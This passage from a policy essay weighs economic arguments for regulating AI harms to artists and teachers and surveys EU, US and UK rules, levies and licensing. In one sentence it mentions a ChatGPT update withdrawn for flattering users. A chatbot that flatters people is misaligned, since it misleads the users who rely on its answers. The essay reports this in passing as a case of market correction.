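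The totals also treat a dollar as equally valuable to everyone. The publisher in the example could pay the illustrator $200 and still be $280 better off, but it has no reason to do so. Whether the illustrator should get some of that money is a question of fairness, which the totals don't measure.

### Which complaints survive

The objection applies to some of the complaints about AI and leaves others standing.

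| Complaint | Who gains what the victim loses? | Does it justify regulation on efficiency grounds? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A generator takes an illustrator's commissions | Buyers, who usually gain more | Not by itself |
| A developer trains on pictures without paying | The developer and its customers | Yes, if artists would otherwise make too few pictures |
| Searches for a painter's name bring up imitations | Partly nobody, because buyers waste time or buy the wrong thing | Yes for the confusion, but not for the competition |
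| Teachers spend extra time checking essays | Nobody | Yes |
| A school wrongly accuses an honest student | Nobody | Yes, though the fault may lie with the school or its detector |

The teachers' complaint holds up best. When an illustrator loses a commission, somebody else gets a cheap picture, but nobody gets the 15 minutes a teacher spends on an essay that a chatbot may have written. That time is a real loss, like the extra laundry that Pigou attributed to smoke in towns, and the time that chatbots save teachers elsewhere doesn't cancel it.

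The case for paying artists whose work developers use in training is more complicated. Training on a picture doesn't use it up, so the economic argument for payment is that it would encourage artists to make new pictures. Pigou noted that inventors often do the public a service they can't charge for, because competitors copy the invention and the price falls. Patents let inventors recover some of that value, and a right to payment for training could do the same for artists.

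It is hard to say how much payment would matter. Pigou thought that most invention was "spontaneous" and that patents mainly steered it in useful directions. Many people draw without being paid, and 50 cents a picture wouldn't persuade many more to start. A specialist whose photographs a developer particularly needs might respond to a much higher price.

The fairness argument is stronger. Illustrators' pictures helped to train the generators that now compete with them, whereas canal companies didn't help to build the railways that replaced them. Many people will think the illustrators therefore deserve a share of the proceeds, whether or not paying them leads to more pictures.

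Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, mention a common reply from economists that governments should redistribute income through taxes and benefits rather than legal rules. Such a system would treat a translator who lost work to AI like a cashier who lost work to a self-checkout machine. That is fair to both, but it doesn't help the translator if the benefits never arrive. It also doesn't help an artist who wants to refuse permission and isn't asking for money.

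### Three other objections

Polinsky and Shavell's article also offers an argument for leaving popular AI products alone. They write that market forces and existing regulation already make widely sold products fairly safe, because customers and officials notice dangerous ones. In the cases researchers had studied, product liability hadn't measurably improved safety, and lawsuits were expensive. ChatGPT is very widely sold, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days and without a court order.

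Polinsky and Shavell, however, don't extend their argument to victims who aren't customers, such as fishermen after an oil spill, and conclude that the case for liability is stronger there. They also rely partly on regulation to make products safer, so their article is a poor argument against having any regulation. In a later reply to two critics, they denied that they wanted to abolish liability for all widely sold products, and said that whether to do so depended on the product.

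Another objection is that rules favour large companies. A law that costs $2 million a year to comply with would take a fifth of the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million, but only 0.01% of the revenue of a company that earns $20 billion. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found some evidence of this after the European Union began to enforce its data protection law in 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for European visitors. They tended to keep the biggest suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of the effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

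Lawmakers can exempt small companies, and California's safety law for the most advanced models applies its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But a threshold like that would have excluded Character.AI, one of the companies whose products seem to have done the most harm, because its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month, or about $64 million a year. Lawsuits favour large companies too. Anthropic paid its settlement and stayed in business, but Ross Intelligence closed because of the cost of its case.

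Regulators also respond to organised groups, which is a problem if the aim is to help people who aren't organised. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit. The towns that delayed electric lighting to protect their own gas plants fit this description. A law that made developers pay for training data could easily end up giving most of the money to publishers and picture agencies, which can afford lobbyists, and very little to the people who made the pictures.

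But unregulated companies respond to organised groups as well. Film studios got new rules for their characters in Sora within three days of the app's launch, while illustrators were still waiting after three years. A law can at least set a default that protects people who never lobbied for it. For example, a requirement that developers ask before using somebody's work would benefit even an illustrator who had never heard of the law. Supporters would still have to persuade legislators to adopt that default, and developers have lobbyists too.

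### The rules in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest set of rules affecting artists and teachers. Companies that provide general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting opt-outs. They must also publish a summary of their training data. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to meet them for older models.

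The summary helps artists only a little in tracing whose work a developer used. Under the Commission's template, developers list their main data collections and the largest 10% of the website domains they copied from, measured by the amount of content. The list of domains would probably include a large art-sharing site but not an illustrator's own website with 400 pictures.

The Act also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, pictures, sound and video so that software can recognise them, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, though the Commission had proposed giving products already on sale more time. It may be the most useful rule for teachers, because it applies to every company that sells in the EU and so removes much of OpenAI's commercial reason for holding back its watermark. Students can still reword marked text,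 and teachers will need a free detector that rarely flags human writing as AI-generated. The Act makes an exception for tools that only help with standard editing, which might protect a student who used a chatbot to correct their English.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, restrict its sale, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives F, the legal term in the company's rule, a value even when no artist can afford to sue. But the fines don't go to artists, and a company can comply with the duty to publish a summary without paying anyone whose work it used.

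In education, the Act concentrates on the software that schools use. It classes AI that grades students or monitors them for cheating during tests as high-risk. This should protect students from false accusations, but it adds to the duties on exam-monitoring companies and does nothing about the chatbots that created the demand for monitoring. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities but, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, not to the public, so the reports put little reputational pressure on companies.

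American states have passed several laws on narrower subjects. California requires developers to publish a summary of the data used to train generative AI, including whether it contains copyrighted material. Another California law, the AI Transparency Act, requires large providers to put hidden marks in AI-generated pictures, video and sound and to offer a free detection tool. The law does not cover text, so it does not help a teacher check whether essays were AI-generated, though it may help an illustrator show that a picture was.

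California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which have attracted more attention, require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their precautions against disasters, such as a model that helps with large cyberattacks. Ramakrishnan notes that they also cover models that commit serious crimes without human supervision. These laws address the risks that worry Kolt most. They don't cover lost commissions or extra marking, which fall far below their thresholds for harm.

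Britain has done less about training. In December 2024 the government proposed letting developers train on copyrighted work unless the owner opted out, and artists protested. The House of Lords voted several times to make developers disclose which copyrighted works they had trained on, but the government kept that duty out of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act required ministers to report on copyright and AI, but gave artists no new rights against developers. Ofcom's powers over X come from a different law, which deals with illegal and harmful content online and doesn't cover economic losses.

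In 2022 Parliament made it a crime in England to sell completed assignments to students over 16. MacCarthy has proposed that an AI company should be liable whenever its chatbot gives advice that would make a human liable. He was thinking of doctors, lawyers and therapists, but if a court extended the idea to homework, a company whose chatbot writes a whole essay for a paying student might also be liable. The company could reply that it didn't know the essay was for a course, which would be more convincing for some requests than for others.

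### Levies, licences, disclosure and school budgets

None of these rules compensates artists or schools for their losses. Governments could do that with a levy on AI companies, a collective licence or public money for schools. They could also extend the disclosure rules.

| | Who pays | What artists get | What schools get | Does it give a company a reason to change its product? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
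| Levy | AI companies and, through prices, their customers | A share of the money | A share, if the law says so | Only if a better product pays less |
| Collective licence | Developers | Payment for training | Nothing | Yes, in what it trains on |
| Mandatory disclosure | Developers, but not much | Evidence of whose work developers used | Easier checking, if it includes marked text | Only if somebody can act on the information |
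| School funding | Taxpayers | Nothing | Money for checking and supervised writing | No |

A levy doesn't require tracing anything. Germany has charged one on recording equipment since 1965, because people used it to copy music at home and nobody could bill them for each song. Organisations that represent musicians and authors distribute the money. An AI levy could work the same way, but the shares might be very small. A levy of 1% on $30 billion of AI sales would raise $300 million, and if three million artists had a claim, each would get $100 before administrative costs.

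A flat levy also wouldn't work as Pigou intended. A company that marked its text would pay the same as one that didn't, so the levy would give companies no reason to mark it. A government could fix this by charging less for chatbots whose essays are easy to recognise. Pigou gave the British petrol duty as a partial example of a tax that pays for the damage, because the government spent the money on the roads that cars wore out. Spending an AI levy on schools would follow the same principle.

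Collective licensing deals with Coase's problem. One organisation negotiates for thousands of artists, so nobody has to spend $300 to arrange a payment of $200. The Nordic countries go further and allow some licences to cover artists who haven't joined the organisation, unless they object. That would help illustrators who don't belong to one, but it is another opt-out, so artists who don't want any machine to train on their pictures would still have to say so. Developers will also be reluctant to pay if the courts decide that they can train for free, so licensing depends partly on the copyright cases. Licensing wouldn't compensate anyone for an imitated style or a lost commission.

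Disclosure is the cheapest of the four and the easiest to combine with the others. It makes harms easier to trace, and artists can more easily arrange a licence or sue once they know who used their work. On its own, it gives a chatbot's customers no new reason to leave. The gaps in companies' securities filings suggest that a disclosure law for diffuse harms would have to specify what companies must report rather than let them decide what matters.

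Governments could give schools money without having to prove which chatbot wrote what. A district with 2,000 teachers who each lose $374 worth of time a year would need about $748,000 a year to make up for it, which it could spend on smaller classes, supervised writing or time to redesign assignments. If schools can avoid the harm more cheaply than chatbot companies, as Coase's argument allows, paying schools to do so may be the best use of the money. But taxpayers would be paying for a cost that AI companies helped create, and OpenAI would have no more reason than before to release its watermark.
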